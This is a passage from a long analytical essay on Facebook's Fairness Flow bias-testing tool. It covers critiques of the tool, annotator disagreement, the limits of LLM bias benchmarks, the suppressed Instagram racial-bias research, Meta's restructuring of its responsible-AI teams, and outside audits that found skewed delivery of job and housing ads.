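Bakalar and colleagues do not claim that passing the test makes such a system fair. They treat whether to distribute job ads by predicted clicks as a product question to be settled before measuring anything. They also allow different thresholds for different groups when errors harm one group more. Showing the ad to anyone with at least a 2% predicted chance of clicking implies that failing to show it to someone who would click is 49 times as bad as showing it to someone who would not. If Facebook decided that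 missing an interested woman was 99 times as bad, the threshold for women would fall to 1%. Cook's reading is therefore unfair to the paper, but the objection still matters in practice, because the software cannot detect whether anyone has made the product decision. Outside researchers had already found skewed delivery of job ads on Facebook.

Differing base rates create another problem, which Cook did not mention. In the table above, the experts' mistakes raise group A's apparent base rate from 10% to 15%. An engineer who noticed the difference could attribute it to group A's behavior and mistake evidence of biased labels for a real difference between the groups.

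*Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2018) tested several common fairness measures on datasets with known flaws. When the groups' true base rates differed, every measure signaled bias even in the dataset that had none, and most barely reacted to biased labels. Facebook's threshold measure was designed to avoid these false alarms, but it can't detect biased labels, because a table of predictions and labels doesn't show whether a high base rate is real. Someone has to check the labels against other evidence.

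### Whose "real truth"?

Keyes objected that Facebook measures accuracy against a single version of "real truth", although labelers in Dubai, Germany and Kosovo might have different ideas of what accuracy means. Keyes also asked where Facebook's experts came from and what made them experts. The post says only that the experts may be subject matter experts at Facebook or experienced labelers.

The paper offers a partial defense. It defines an expert as someone skilled in applying the written policy, so the expert judges whether a post breaks Facebook's rule, not whether it offends people in a particular country. That question can have one right answer even if people disagree about whether the rule is good. But this defense works only for rules that require little judgment, and rules about hate speech and bullying require a lot.

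For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), Lee, Jung and colleagues asked 1,061 people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label English-language posts as hateful or not. Annotators first read definitions and examples of hate speech. Each of the 1,580 posts received five labels from each country, and the majority label became that country's answer. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74%. If South Africa's majority labels had been the ground truth, Singapore's would have been counted as wrong on about a quarter of the posts.

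Some of this disagreement is between individuals rather than countries. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues also compared random groups of annotators drawn from all five countries, and these agreed with each other more than the countries did on average. The remaining disagreement came mostly from sarcasm and divisive topics. The researchers had chosen posts that were likely to be hateful, so the disagreement rate across everything on Facebook would be much lower. But the choice of expert matters for the difficult posts, since moderators rarely need help with the rest.

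Annotators also disagree most where a fairness test most needs reliable labels. *D3CODE* (2024), a study of how people in different regions judge offensive language, found more disagreement about items that mentioned particular social groups than about items with moral content or randomly selected items. Even the random items came from a pool already known to be contentious.

Recruiting experts from the affected group would help, but it would not produce a single truth either. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators about posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.06 and 0.21 depending on the slur, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Only 21 people completed the task, all recruited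 through networks for AI researchers, and they received no training or written policy to apply. The study therefore cannot show how much trained experts would agree, but it does undermine the idea that one member of a community can speak for the rest.

Replacing human annotators with AI does not remove disagreement over labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared language models as annotators on a safety dataset and found that each pair gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of the samples, even when both models came from the same family.

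Keyes was right that Fairness Flow assumes a single truth. It treats the experts' labels as correct, so a cultural disagreement between experts and labelers would look like a problem with the labelers, either difficulty with a group's posts or a wrong threshold. Engineers could partly fix this simply by running the same test twice, with expert panels from different countries, and comparing the results. Neither the post nor the paper mentions doing this.

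### Overlapping identities

Keyes also said it was unclear whether the system could "recognise the intersecting nature of multiple group identities". Testing gender and race separately can hide a serious problem. Suppose a classifier misses 30% of the bullying aimed at Black women and white men, but 10% of the bullying aimed at Black men and white women. If the four groups receive equal amounts of bullying, the miss rate is 20% for women, men, Black people and white people alike.

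Bakalar and colleagues also cite a real case, the 2018 discovery that IBM's software for classifying gender from faces did badly on dark-skinned people, especially women. IBM reported cutting the error rate for dark-skinned women almost tenfold after training a system on more representative data.

Facebook's post gives gender and age as examples of groups but does not mention combinations. The paper says that an analyst could compare "intersections of these groups". The software probably allows this, since an engineer could enter "women over 40" as a group as easily as "women". But Facebook has published no result for any such group, so this answers Keyes's doubt only in principle. For combinations that include race or religion, Facebook often lacked the data.

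Sample size is a bigger obstacle than software. Two genders, five age bands and ten languages make 100 combinations. If Facebook had expert labels for 10,000 posts, each combination would have 100 posts on average. If 2% of posts were violations, each combination would have only two violations on average. A false negative rate calculated from two violations can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Testing more groups also makes large gaps more likely by chance. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) overlooked this in an early draft of *AgentFairBench*. They compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two runs of the same test, found a ratio of about 2.4, and concluded that the AI models discriminated substantially. They then calculated that six groups with no real differences would produce a ratio of about 2.25, because the range of six random numbers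 is usually wider than the gap between two. Fairness Flow's reports include statistical confidence and power, which should help, but Facebook does not explain whether the tool corrects for the number of groups.

### Was the method standard?

Besides calling the tool standard, Keyes said that people had been suggesting the idea three years earlier. This is correct for the basic comparison between groups. By 2021 any engineer could do much the same with free software such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, published in 2018, or Microsoft's Fairlearn, published in 2020. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reports more than 175,000 downloads of AI Fairness 360 and 390,000 of Fairlearn by February 2022. LinkedIn had its own system for very large datasets, which measured bias in training data as well as in models and tested whether differences between subgroups were statistically significant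 (*LiFT*, 2020).

But Facebook launched Fairness Flow in 2018, three years before the post. The criticism therefore applies better to the 2021 announcement than to the original tool, which came out at about the same time as IBM's.

Bakalar and colleagues write that Facebook's solutions, "taken individually", are not entirely novel, and present their contribution as the experience of fitting them into large production systems. The most unusual part is the use of Signal Detection Theory to check labelers. According to the paper, work on algorithmic fairness often acknowledged that labels might be biased but rarely measured that bias. An engineer could use Fairlearn to compare labelers' error rates by group, but would have to add the calculation that separates a labeler's threshold from the difficulty of the posts.

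The public toolkits also had limits. According to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), IBM advised using AI Fairness 360 only for allocating things or assessing risk, and only with well-defined protected groups. That advice would exclude a lot of content moderation.

They do offer algorithms for reducing the bias they find, which Facebook left out on purpose. Bakalar and colleagues argue that forcing a model to satisfy a fairness measure during training often hides the cause of the bias and makes the model worse. They want engineers to find and fix the cause instead, which might be too little training data, missing information about each case, or a badly chosen target. This position is reasonable, but it means nothing improves unless somebody investigates.

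Fairness Flow's use of a standard method is not a flaw, and familiar methods are easier to check. It matters more that Facebook keeps the tool's code and results private, whereas anyone can inspect Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360.

### Models without labels

Facebook acknowledged that its recommended testing methods covered only some supervised models. This excluded *self-supervised* models, which learn from unlabeled data, for example by predicting missing words. VentureBeat noted that Yann LeCun had recently called removing bias from such systems "a complicated issue" that might require further training on specially selected data.

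The company later published several resources that reach further, all for computer vision. In April 2021 it released Casual Conversations, a set of videos of about 3,000 paid participants who stated their own age and gender. Meta (2022) added three tests for vision models, including self-supervised ones. The tests check whether a model attaches offensive labels to pictures of people, whether it works equally well on images from different parts of the world, and whether what it has learned about faces and other features differs between groups. Meta found that large self-supervised models trained on varied, unfiltered internet images were the most promising, though even the best models still had significant gaps.

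Meta released FACET, a set of more than 30,000 images showing 50,000 people, in August 2023. According to Axios' *Meta releases tool to detect computer vision bias*, researchers can use it to test whether a model is worse at recognizing people with dark skin, and whether curly hair makes the problem worse. Keyes had asked about this kind of combined test. However, FACET relies on experts' judgments of perceived gender and skin tone, so the problem of whose labels to trust remains. And because FACET is a fixed, public collection of images, good results on it do not show how Meta's models treat the posts and ads on its platforms.

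### Measuring bias in generative models

Language models that write text make the problem harder. A bullying classifier gives each post one score, which an engineer can compare with a label, but a request for a bedtime story has no correct answer and no decision threshold.

*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) divides existing bias tests into three kinds. Templated tests change a word such as "he" or "she" in a fixed sentence and compare the results. Multiple-choice tests ask questions that invite a stereotype. Generative tests let the model write freely, though often from simple, unnatural prompts.

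The best-known multiple-choice test is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be bad at reasoning. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

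Bias tests generally agreed poorly on how to rank the models. The correlation between two tests' rankings was often close to zero, and sometimes negative. Rankings for race and gender on the same test were more alike than rankings for gender on two different tests, which suggests that a test's design affects the rankings more than the kind of bias it is meant to detect does. Desai and colleagues caution that the tests may measure different but real kinds of bias, in which case no single score can represent them all. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, had also found that widely used methods rank the same models differently.

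A model's score on a fairness test can depend on how the questions are formatted. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same questions in 22 formats, which differed only in how the answer choices looked and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. They ran each format five times and calculated how much of the variation in a model's score on a given topic came from the format and how much from chance. For a typical model and topic, format accounted for 55–61% of the variation on the BBQ benchmark and 85–90% on a second benchmark.

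On BBQ's scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, one model's score for stereotypes about physical appearance was 0.122 in one question format and −0.002 in another. Tang and colleagues describe this as a 57-fold difference and a change of direction, which is a little dramatic because −0.002 is practically zero. Still, a company could make the same model look mildly biased or almost perfectly fair by changing the layout of the questions.

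### Do the tests predict behavior in use?

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three artificial tests for stereotypes about gender and occupation with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, describing imaginary users of a product, and writing exercises for people learning English. Choosing the model that looked least biased on the artificial tests worked no better than choosing at random.

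Among three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, for example, the middle one did best on all three artificial tests. On the realistic tasks, it did best in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. Results on the realistic tasks did not agree with each other either, so a good result for bedtime stories is a poor predictor of the result for English exercises. Lum and colleagues studied only seven models, all now old, and one type of stereotype. Still, the newer work on benchmarks gives no reason to think the problem has gone away.

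The mismatch may arise partly because a model behaves differently when a question is obviously about bias. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that measured gender bias depended on how the test framed the task, and warned that "testing mode" behavior might not carry over to ordinary use.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested leading models on screening job applicants. Simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working when the prompts included realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, although earlier studies had suggested that such instructions were enough. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between racial or gender groups. Karvonen and Marks had more success when they found the patterns of activity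 inside the model associated with race and gender and neutralized them.

The bias may also run in an unexpected direction. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favored women when they assessed Japanese résumés, and that telling them to be fair did not remove the effect. Morla and colleagues asked four models to make decisions about hiring, loans and medical urgency, using profiles that were identical except for names suggesting different races and genders. Consistent differences appeared only in hiring, where names suggesting white men received the lowest scores. These effects were small, at most about a third of the normal variation between repeated answers. The benchmark is meant for AI agents, but each decision was a single response from a model that used no tools.

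Testing on real conversations avoids much of the artificiality. For *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers took the first message of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new replies as if the user had a different name, such as Mary instead of John. A language model then judged whether the difference between two replies reflected a harmful stereotype. Because replies vary at random, the researchers subtracted cases where each name got the reply that fit the other's stereotype.

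For gender, the rate was below 0.1% across random English prompts. It was higher for open-ended tasks and exceeded 2% when an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote stories. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of replies. Across combinations of race and gender, gender stereotypes were strongest for white-sounding names.

This is better evidence about real use than a BBQ score, but it has familiar weaknesses. The judge's ratings matched human ratings well for gender and less well for race, so the low rates for racial stereotypes are less certain. Changing the name also does not capture differences in how people write or what they ask about. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot reproduce the results because the conversations are private, but they published how OpenAI's models receive a user's name and profile so that other researchers can run similar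 tests with their own conversations.

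## Who had to use the tool, and who acted on the results?

Keyes also objected that Facebook did not make its teams use Fairness Flow. They summarized the company's message to VentureBeat as "we don't even make everyone do the thing". Facebook had already called the tool optional. Hao reported that none of the teams working directly on the news feed, advertising or other products had to test their models for fairness. Facebook had guidelines on which definition of fairness to use in a given situation, but it did not enforce them.

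### Optional fairness tests, routine engagement tests

Facebook took a different approach to engagement, meaning how much people like, comment on and share posts. Krishna Gade, who managed engineering for the news feed from 2016 to 2018, told Hao that teams first tried a new model on a small share of users and measured its effect on engagement. They did this for models that caught rule-breaking posts as well as those that ranked the feed. If engagement fell too far, the team discarded the model. Otherwise it released the model and kept monitoring it, and Gade's engineers got notifications when likes or comments were down. Nobody had to check whether the model worked worse for some groups.

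The founders of SAIL, the team that became Responsible AI, hoped it would eventually evaluate AI projects across the company and stop those that broke its guidelines, but in March 2021 its role was still advisory.

Facebook also tied pay incentives to engagement and growth. Time an engineer spent running Fairness Flow did not count toward those targets, and a bad result might lead to changes that reduced engagement or growth. Hao writes that employees learned to drop projects that met resistance from above, because their performance reviews and salaries depended on completing projects. These incentives make it likely that teams neglected the tool, but do not prove that they did. Some teams used it voluntarily, including the one behind the Indian election classifier.

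Teams that used Fairness Flow also chose the fairness measure. In Facebook's *How we’re using Fairness Flow to help build AI* (2021), Kloumann and Tannen explain that the right choice requires a deep understanding of the product and its users. That is true, but it lets a team pick the test it will have to pass. The hypothetical bullying classifier described earlier missed a larger share of the bullying from group B but had about the same implied threshold for both groups. A team could avoid having to explain the gap in miss rates by reporting only the thresholds. Facebook was building software that would let teams explore the implications of different measures before choosing one. This could help engineers think through a trade-off or find the most flattering number. Requiring teams to record their choice before seeing any results would reduce that risk, but the post does not mention such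 a rule.

Outsiders could not check any of this, because Facebook did not publish the results. The 2021 post contains no error rate for any product.

### The Instagram research

In July 2020, NBC News reported, citing current and former Facebook employees, that company researchers had studied proposed rules in mid-2019 for the system that automatically disables Instagram accounts for bullying and other violations. Under those rules, the system was about 50% more likely to disable the accounts of users whose activity suggested they were Black than of users whose activity suggested they were white. According to The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors*, employees told NBC that managers had ordered them to stop the research and not to share it with colleagues.

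VentureBeat wrote in 2021 that Instagram's system had disabled Black users' accounts 50% more often, but the researchers had tested only proposed rules. According to Gizmodo's *Facebook Researchers Say Higher-Ups Ignored Their Findings on Instagram’s Racist Algorithm*, Instagram launched a revised version, and employees said the company barred them from testing it for racial bias. No public figure appears to exist for the rules Instagram actually used. Gizmodo also writes that the researchers took their findings to Zuckerberg, whereas The Hill mentions only managers.

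Facebook replied that the method was flawed and, according to The Daily Beast's *FB Execs Ignored Research Showing Instagram’s Algorithm Banned Black Users*, said it had halted the work for that reason. Alex Schultz, the vice president of growth and analytics, denied that the company had ignored research. He told The Hill that it had added standards to make sure its analysis of bias was "rigorous and ethical". Gizmodo noted that Facebook did not deny imposing a moratorium.

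The criticism of the method may have been right. The researchers did not know users' race and had to infer it from activity. Random errors in these guesses would make a real gap look smaller. Suppose the rules would disable the accounts of 4 in 1,000 Black users and 2 in 1,000 white users, and a fifth of the people in each inferred group really belong to the other. The measured rates would be 3.6 and 2.4 per 1,000, so a real difference of 100% would appear as 50%. But if the errors were not random, the measured gap could be larger than the real one. This could happen if certain slang made the researchers more likely to classify a user as Black and also made the system more likely to disable the account.

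A difference in how often the system disables accounts also does not show whether those accounts had broken the rules. By the standard in Bakalar and colleagues' paper, the difference would indicate bias only if the system acted on weaker evidence against Black users. To find out, the researchers would have needed to compare the system's decisions with reliable labels for accounts from both groups, which is the kind of comparison Fairness Flow makes. Reports on the case do not mention the tool, although Facebook had launched it the year before.

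These are reasons to do a better study. Schultz also cited ethical concerns, and inferring people's race without asking them does raise some. Those concerns might justify a pause while Facebook looked for another method, but Instagram launched its revised rules without letting these researchers test them.

NBC also obtained a chart that an employee had posted internally in July 2019. It compared the hate speech that Facebook's tools removed automatically with the hate speech that users reported. The tools removed a higher proportion of attacks on white people than users reported, and a lower proportion of attacks on Black, Jewish and transgender people. Facebook's policy may partly explain this, because it treated insults to white people and to Black people as equally serious. Fairness Flow does not measure whether a policy is fair, but it could in principle have detected whether the tools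 were worse at recognizing attacks on minorities, which would be a fault in implementation.

Facebook hired outside auditors to examine its civil rights record. They said the company had not told them the details of research showing that its algorithms disproportionately harmed minorities, according to a Washington Post story carried by the Press Herald in November 2021.

Facebook returned to the question in the week of the NBC report, when it announced new teams to study racial effects on its platforms. In its January 2023 progress report, Meta (2023) described a research project that invited Instagram users in the United States to state their race and used encryption to keep individual answers private, even from Meta. The company said this improved its ability to measure differences in people's experience by race, but it gave no findings.

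### Two meanings of fairness

Hao's reporting on misinformation describes people who did act on measured differences between groups, but in a way the Responsible AI team thought was wrong. After Republicans began to complain of anti-conservative bias in 2016, Joel Kaplan's policy team started reviewing how misinformation-detection models affected conservatives. Facebook attached about 200 "traits", including political leaning, to each user's profile. Some were supplied by the user and others were estimated by models. Kaplan's team used these traits to group users with largely conservative interests and examined how moderation decisions would affect their posts.

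The Responsible AI team later wrote a case study on this situation for Fairness Flow's documentation. The team advised that a fair model need not affect conservatives and liberals equally. If either group posted a greater share of misinformation, "as judged by public consensus", the model should flag a greater share of that group's posts. According to Hao, members of Kaplan's team believed instead that a model should not affect conservatives more than liberals. When one did, they stopped its launch and demanded a change.

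In a hypothetical example, conservatives and liberals each publish 10,000 posts, and 400 of the conservative posts and 200 of the liberal posts are misinformation. A model that catches 80% of the misinformation from each side, with no false alarms, flags 320 conservative posts and 160 liberal ones. This result would be acceptable under the documentation. To satisfy the policy team, engineers would have to either let another 160 false conservative posts through, which would cut the share caught from 80% to 40%, or flag 160 accurate liberal posts. The policy team was in effect demanding statistical parity, the definition of fairness that Bakalar and colleagues rejected.

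A former researcher told Hao that Kaplan's team once blocked the release of a model for detecting medical misinformation because it had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. The team said the researchers had to fix the discrepancy first. The researcher thought a model altered this way "would have literally no impact on the actual problem".

It was fine to look for a partisan gap, because a gap could have been a sign of biased labels. "Public consensus" is also an uncertain standard for a disputed political claim. The right response to that worry is to check the labels, because requiring equal effects fixes the result in advance, whether or not the labels are correct.

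The story of the blocked model has one source, an unnamed former researcher. Hao also cites newspaper reports of similar interventions. The Wall Street Journal reported that Kaplan's team had used the argument about conservative bias in 2018 to shelve a project that researchers thought would make Facebook less divisive. The Washington Post and The New York Times reported that policy executives had weakened other measures. Facebook disputed the Journal's reporting and the Times's characterization. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team told Hao that the newspapers had mischaracterized these individual instances, and declined to comment on the record about the retraining of misinformation models. Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, called the core narrative of Hao's article incorrect, but VentureBeat found that he made no effort to dispute its facts.

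Kaplan had not used Fairness Flow, as the magazine's correction makes clear. Many of the incidents also happened before Facebook adopted the tool, so they are not evidence that its results were wrong. But if Hao's sources are right, the policy team could block a launch that did not meet its own definition of fairness, while the Responsible AI team could not make anyone apply the definition in its guidelines. Hao warned that engineers who adopted the policy team's definition could use Fairness Flow to systematically protect misinformation.

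### Was bias the wrong problem to put first?

Some critics thought that even a compulsory, well-run fairness test would not address the main problem. Hao showed the Responsible AI team's documentation to Rumman Chowdhury, whose company Parity advised firms on the responsible use of AI. Chowdhury found the work "oddly removed from Facebook as a product" and was surprised that it discussed fairness and inclusion but not the harms then in the news. Ellery Roberts Biddle, editorial director of Ranking Digital Rights, a nonprofit that studies technology companies' effects on human rights, asked about Facebook's recommendations of extremist groups: "If everyone gets the recommendation, does that mean it was fair?"

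Biddle's example shows a real limit of Fairness Flow. In 2016 a Facebook researcher found that the company's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all joins to extremist groups. Comparing men with women, or speakers of different languages, could show that those tools worked equally well for everybody. But whether to recommend such groups at all is, in the terms of Facebook's own paper, a question about the product, and Fairness Flow cannot answer it.

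Facebook argued in its defense that other people were responsible for that question. Quiñonero Candela told Hao it was "not feasible" for his team to study everything, and a spokesperson said that Facebook divided the work on misinformation among the teams with the relevant expertise. Hao replied that no team had a mandate to limit misinformation by changing the recommendation systems. She also pointed out that Schroepfer had earlier described a dedicated central team as the company's "best practice" for important, poorly defined problems.

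This is a stronger objection to Facebook's priorities than to the tool. Bias testing can also help protect people from harmful content. In India, for example, a model that underestimated political content in one language would have left speakers of that language less protected from interference. But Facebook could have tested every classifier for such gaps and still done nothing about what its recommendation systems promoted.

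### What happened to the promises?

Facebook's only dated promise in 2021 was to have model cards for all Instagram models before the end of 2022. The March post said the cards included a Fairness Flow assessment, but Instagram's Equity team, which ran the program, described something less demanding. In *Equity updates*, Brooks, Houston and Wadsworth (2021) call the cards "a checklist" that works much like a questionnaire and prompts teams to consider a model's effects before launch. They say that teams used the cards for temporary measures against misinformation and violent content before the 2020 US election, and that the program would expand over the next 18 months. They do not mention Fairness Flow or any required measurement, so even a complete set of cards would not necessarily mean that Instagram had tested every model.

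Facebook repeated the target in June 2021. Meta's January 2023 progress report, published less than two weeks after the deadline, covers model cards for several language models the company had released to researchers. It does not cover the Instagram program or mention Fairness Flow. There appears to be no public record of whether Instagram met the target.

Facebook gave no date for its second promise, to make fairness assessments compulsory. Its June 2021 post on the "five pillars" of responsible AI went a little further than it had in March (Facebook, 2021). The company said it had developed a way to rate the "fairness maturity" of its products and was starting to include this in the goals of product teams within its AI organization. It aimed eventually to require similar goals of every product team in the company, and to extend measurements like Fairness Flow's to all its AI products. Such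 goals are weaker than a test that a model must pass before release, but they would at least have given managers a reason to ask about the results.

That November, Meta still listed its civil rights auditors' call for mandatory bias testing as "under evaluation", according to Engadget's *Meta is still working on changes recommended*. It gave the same answer on mandatory bias training for everyone who built models. *An Update on Meta’s Civil Rights Progress* (Austin, 2023) highlights civil rights training for employees across the company, a new dataset for testing AI models and a system for distributing ads more equitably, but no general requirement to test for fairness. As part of a legal settlement, Meta did commit to regular measurements of who saw certain ads under that system. There appears to be no public record that Meta made fairness assessments compulsory for its models generally.

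### The teams break up

An optional tool depends heavily on the people who maintain it and persuade others to use it. Meta began to lose some of the expertise around the tool in September 2022, when it disbanded its Responsible Innovation team. This separate group of about two dozen engineers and ethics specialists looked for potential harms in new products and gathered outside views on fairness. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) reports that Meta intended to reassign most of them but did not guarantee everyone a job. The company said it remained committed to the team's aims.

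The Responsible AI team was restructured and had some layoffs in 2023, according to Startup Daily. In November Meta dispersed the remaining members. Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023) reports that most went to generative AI and some to AI infrastructure. Meta said the move would bring them closer to the development of its main products and that they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

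That explanation is plausible. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University told TechTarget that the change might be a strategic redistribution, though he also suggested that the team might not have contributed enough to revenue. Specialists who work alongside engineers may influence a product earlier than an advisory team can, and Facebook had said in 2021 that choosing a fairness measure required close knowledge of the product. But most of these specialists moved to generative AI, whereas the established uses of Fairness Flow were in classifiers, such as those that moderate posts. Meta did not explain in its statement who would test those models or maintain the tool.

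### Automated reviews

Product teams could skip Fairness Flow, but Meta did have one compulsory process that formally included fairness, its Privacy Review. Under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, the company had to review new products for privacy risks. In June 2021 Facebook listed fairness among the expectations that guided this review, though it is unclear how closely reviewers looked at bias in models.

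In 2025 Meta began to automate its risk reviews. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report on internal documents, describes a plan to automate up to 90% of them. Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before Meta released it to billions of users. Now the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team then verifies for itself that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, including those that raise new risks, but no longer by default. The product team decides whether to ask for a human review.

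Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected to this for much the same reasons that critics had objected to Fairness Flow. He told NPR that product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that the company judges them on how quickly they launch products and not mainly on privacy. He also said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

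Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, kept human experts for new and complex issues, and audited the automated decisions. However, the documents showed that it was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at the company, thought automation could reduce duplicated work if people kept a check on it. Meta's European headquarters in Ireland was to keep oversight of products for users in the European Union.

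In *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that AI is unfit for the task because it can only repeat patterns from past assessments. Their claim that it cannot identify new risks is too sweeping, since a language model can raise a problem that no earlier reviewer mentioned. They have better grounds to worry that a system trained on Meta's past approvals would learn the company's past tolerance for risk, although NPR's report does not say how Meta trained its system. They want regulators to require risk assessments and companies to publish them.

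NPR's report does not mention fairness tests, so we can't tell from it whether the new questionnaire includes questions about bias or whether a team can answer without measuring anything. Meta also does not appear to have said publicly in 2026 whether it still uses Fairness Flow or how it tests its models for fairness across the company.

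## What have outsiders found by testing Facebook's ad delivery?

Outsiders cannot run Fairness Flow, but they can buy ads, and Facebook tells every advertiser roughly who saw an ad. Since 2019, researchers have used those reports to test the company's software without its help. They have repeatedly found that Facebook shows different job ads to very different groups, even when the advertiser asks it to reach everyone.

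An advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an ad, for example all adults in North Carolina. This is called *targeting*. The platform then chooses which of those people see the ad, which is called *ad delivery*. Facebook once told a court that advertisers alone choose where, how and when their ads appear, which omits the platform's role in delivery.

Whenever Facebook has space to show someone an ad, it holds an auction to choose which one. An ad's value in the auction is the advertiser's bid, multiplied by the estimated chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, plus a score for the ad's quality. Suppose an employer bids $1 per click on a job ad, and Facebook predicts a 3% chance that one man will click and a 1% chance that one woman will. Ignoring quality, the ad is worth 3 cents for him and 1 cent for her. If a competing ad is worth 2 cents for either of them, he sees the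 job ad and she sees the competing ad, although the employer bid the same for both.

To test delivery, researchers run two or more ads at the same time with the same target audience, budget and settings, and vary only the content, such as the picture or the job. One ad's audience might be 60% male just because more men were online that day or other companies were bidding heavily to reach women. But those conditions affect all the ads equally, so if one ad reaches 60% men and another 40%, the difference comes from how the platform treats their content.

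### Lumberjacks and supermarket cashiers

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) established the method for testing Facebook's ad delivery from outside. The researchers spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads. In the main experiment, they advertised eleven kinds of job to the same target audience for 24 hours, using five pictures for each job. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the audience for janitor ads was over 65% female and over 75% Black. In the most extreme cases, the audience for a supermarket cashier ad was 85% female and the audience for a taxi driver ad was 75% Black.

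Facebook reports viewers' gender but not their race, so Ali and colleagues inferred race from location. North Carolina's public voter records include each voter's race. The researchers uploaded a list of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, and Facebook matched the names to accounts. When Facebook reported a view in Raleigh, for example, the researchers could infer that the viewer was white. They excluded the roughly 10% of views that came from outside the chosen areas.

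This method can confuse race with geography. To address this, Ali and colleagues ran each housing ad a second time with the areas reversed. The audience was still an estimated 27% white for luxury rentals and 49% white for cheap houses for sale. They did not reverse the areas for the job ads, so the racial differences there are less certain than the gender differences.

They also found that part of the skew came from price. The same ad's audience was over 55% men on a very low budget and under 45% men on a high one, probably because other advertisers bid more for women and ads with small budgets lose those auctions. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, ads for science and technology education reached mostly men, even though women were more likely to click.

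The ad's picture had a larger effect. With no text or picture, an ad linking to a bodybuilding site reached an audience that was 48% men, and an ad linking to a cosmetics site reached one that was 40% men. With pictures, the bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% men and the cosmetics ad's was over 90% women. When Ali and colleagues swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions reversed within an hour, without any significant change in how often men and women clicked.

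In one test, the researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. The ads targeted all adults in the United States, but the audience was about 60% men for the masculine pictures and about 45% men for the feminine ones. Since users couldn't see the pictures, their reactions could not have caused the difference. Facebook's software must have been analyzing the image files and predicting who would be interested.

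The US Department of Housing and Urban Development was suing Facebook over housing ads, and Facebook had said the department had "no evidence" that its ad delivery system created discrimination. The experiment provided such evidence, though only for the researchers' own ads. At Facebook's request, the researchers relabeled their graphs to make clear that the racial figures were estimates.

### Taking gender out of the data

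An obvious remedy is to stop the software from using gender, age or race. Facebook tried a version of this after settling a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and others in March 2019. Its Lookalike Audiences tool takes an advertiser's list of people and finds other users who resemble them. For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook replaced it with Special Ad Audiences, which ignored age, gender, zip code and several other profile fields.

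*Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) compared Facebook's Lookalike and Special Ad audience tools. When both audiences were built from a list of women, the same ad reached 96.1% women through the Lookalike audience and 91.2% through the Special Ad audience. The newer Special Ad tool did not use gender directly, but it still used behavior that differs between men and women.

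For race, they checked how many known voters each tool had included. Starting from a list of Black voters, the new tool included 62% of a large sample of Black voters and 12% of a similar sample of white voters. The old tool's figures were 61% and 16%, so the gap had not narrowed. In twenty repetitions with other lists, though, the new tool was slightly less skewed. These figures are only suggestive, because most people in the audiences did not appear in the voter records.

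The team then acted as if it were Facebook trying to recruit people similar to its current staff. They generated over 12 million possible @fb.com email addresses and asked for a Special Ad audience based on them. Facebook matched about 11,000 of the addresses to accounts. Men made up 88% of the people reached by a job ad aimed at that audience, compared with 54% for an audience based on random phone numbers.

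Sapiezynski and colleagues stressed that Facebook had built the tool correctly and complied with the settlement, but that this was not enough. Ad delivery then added its own skew. When they showed ads to the audience based on random numbers, 72% of the people reached by ads for supermarket jobs were women, and 66% of those reached by ads for artificial intelligence jobs were men.

### Could qualifications explain the difference?

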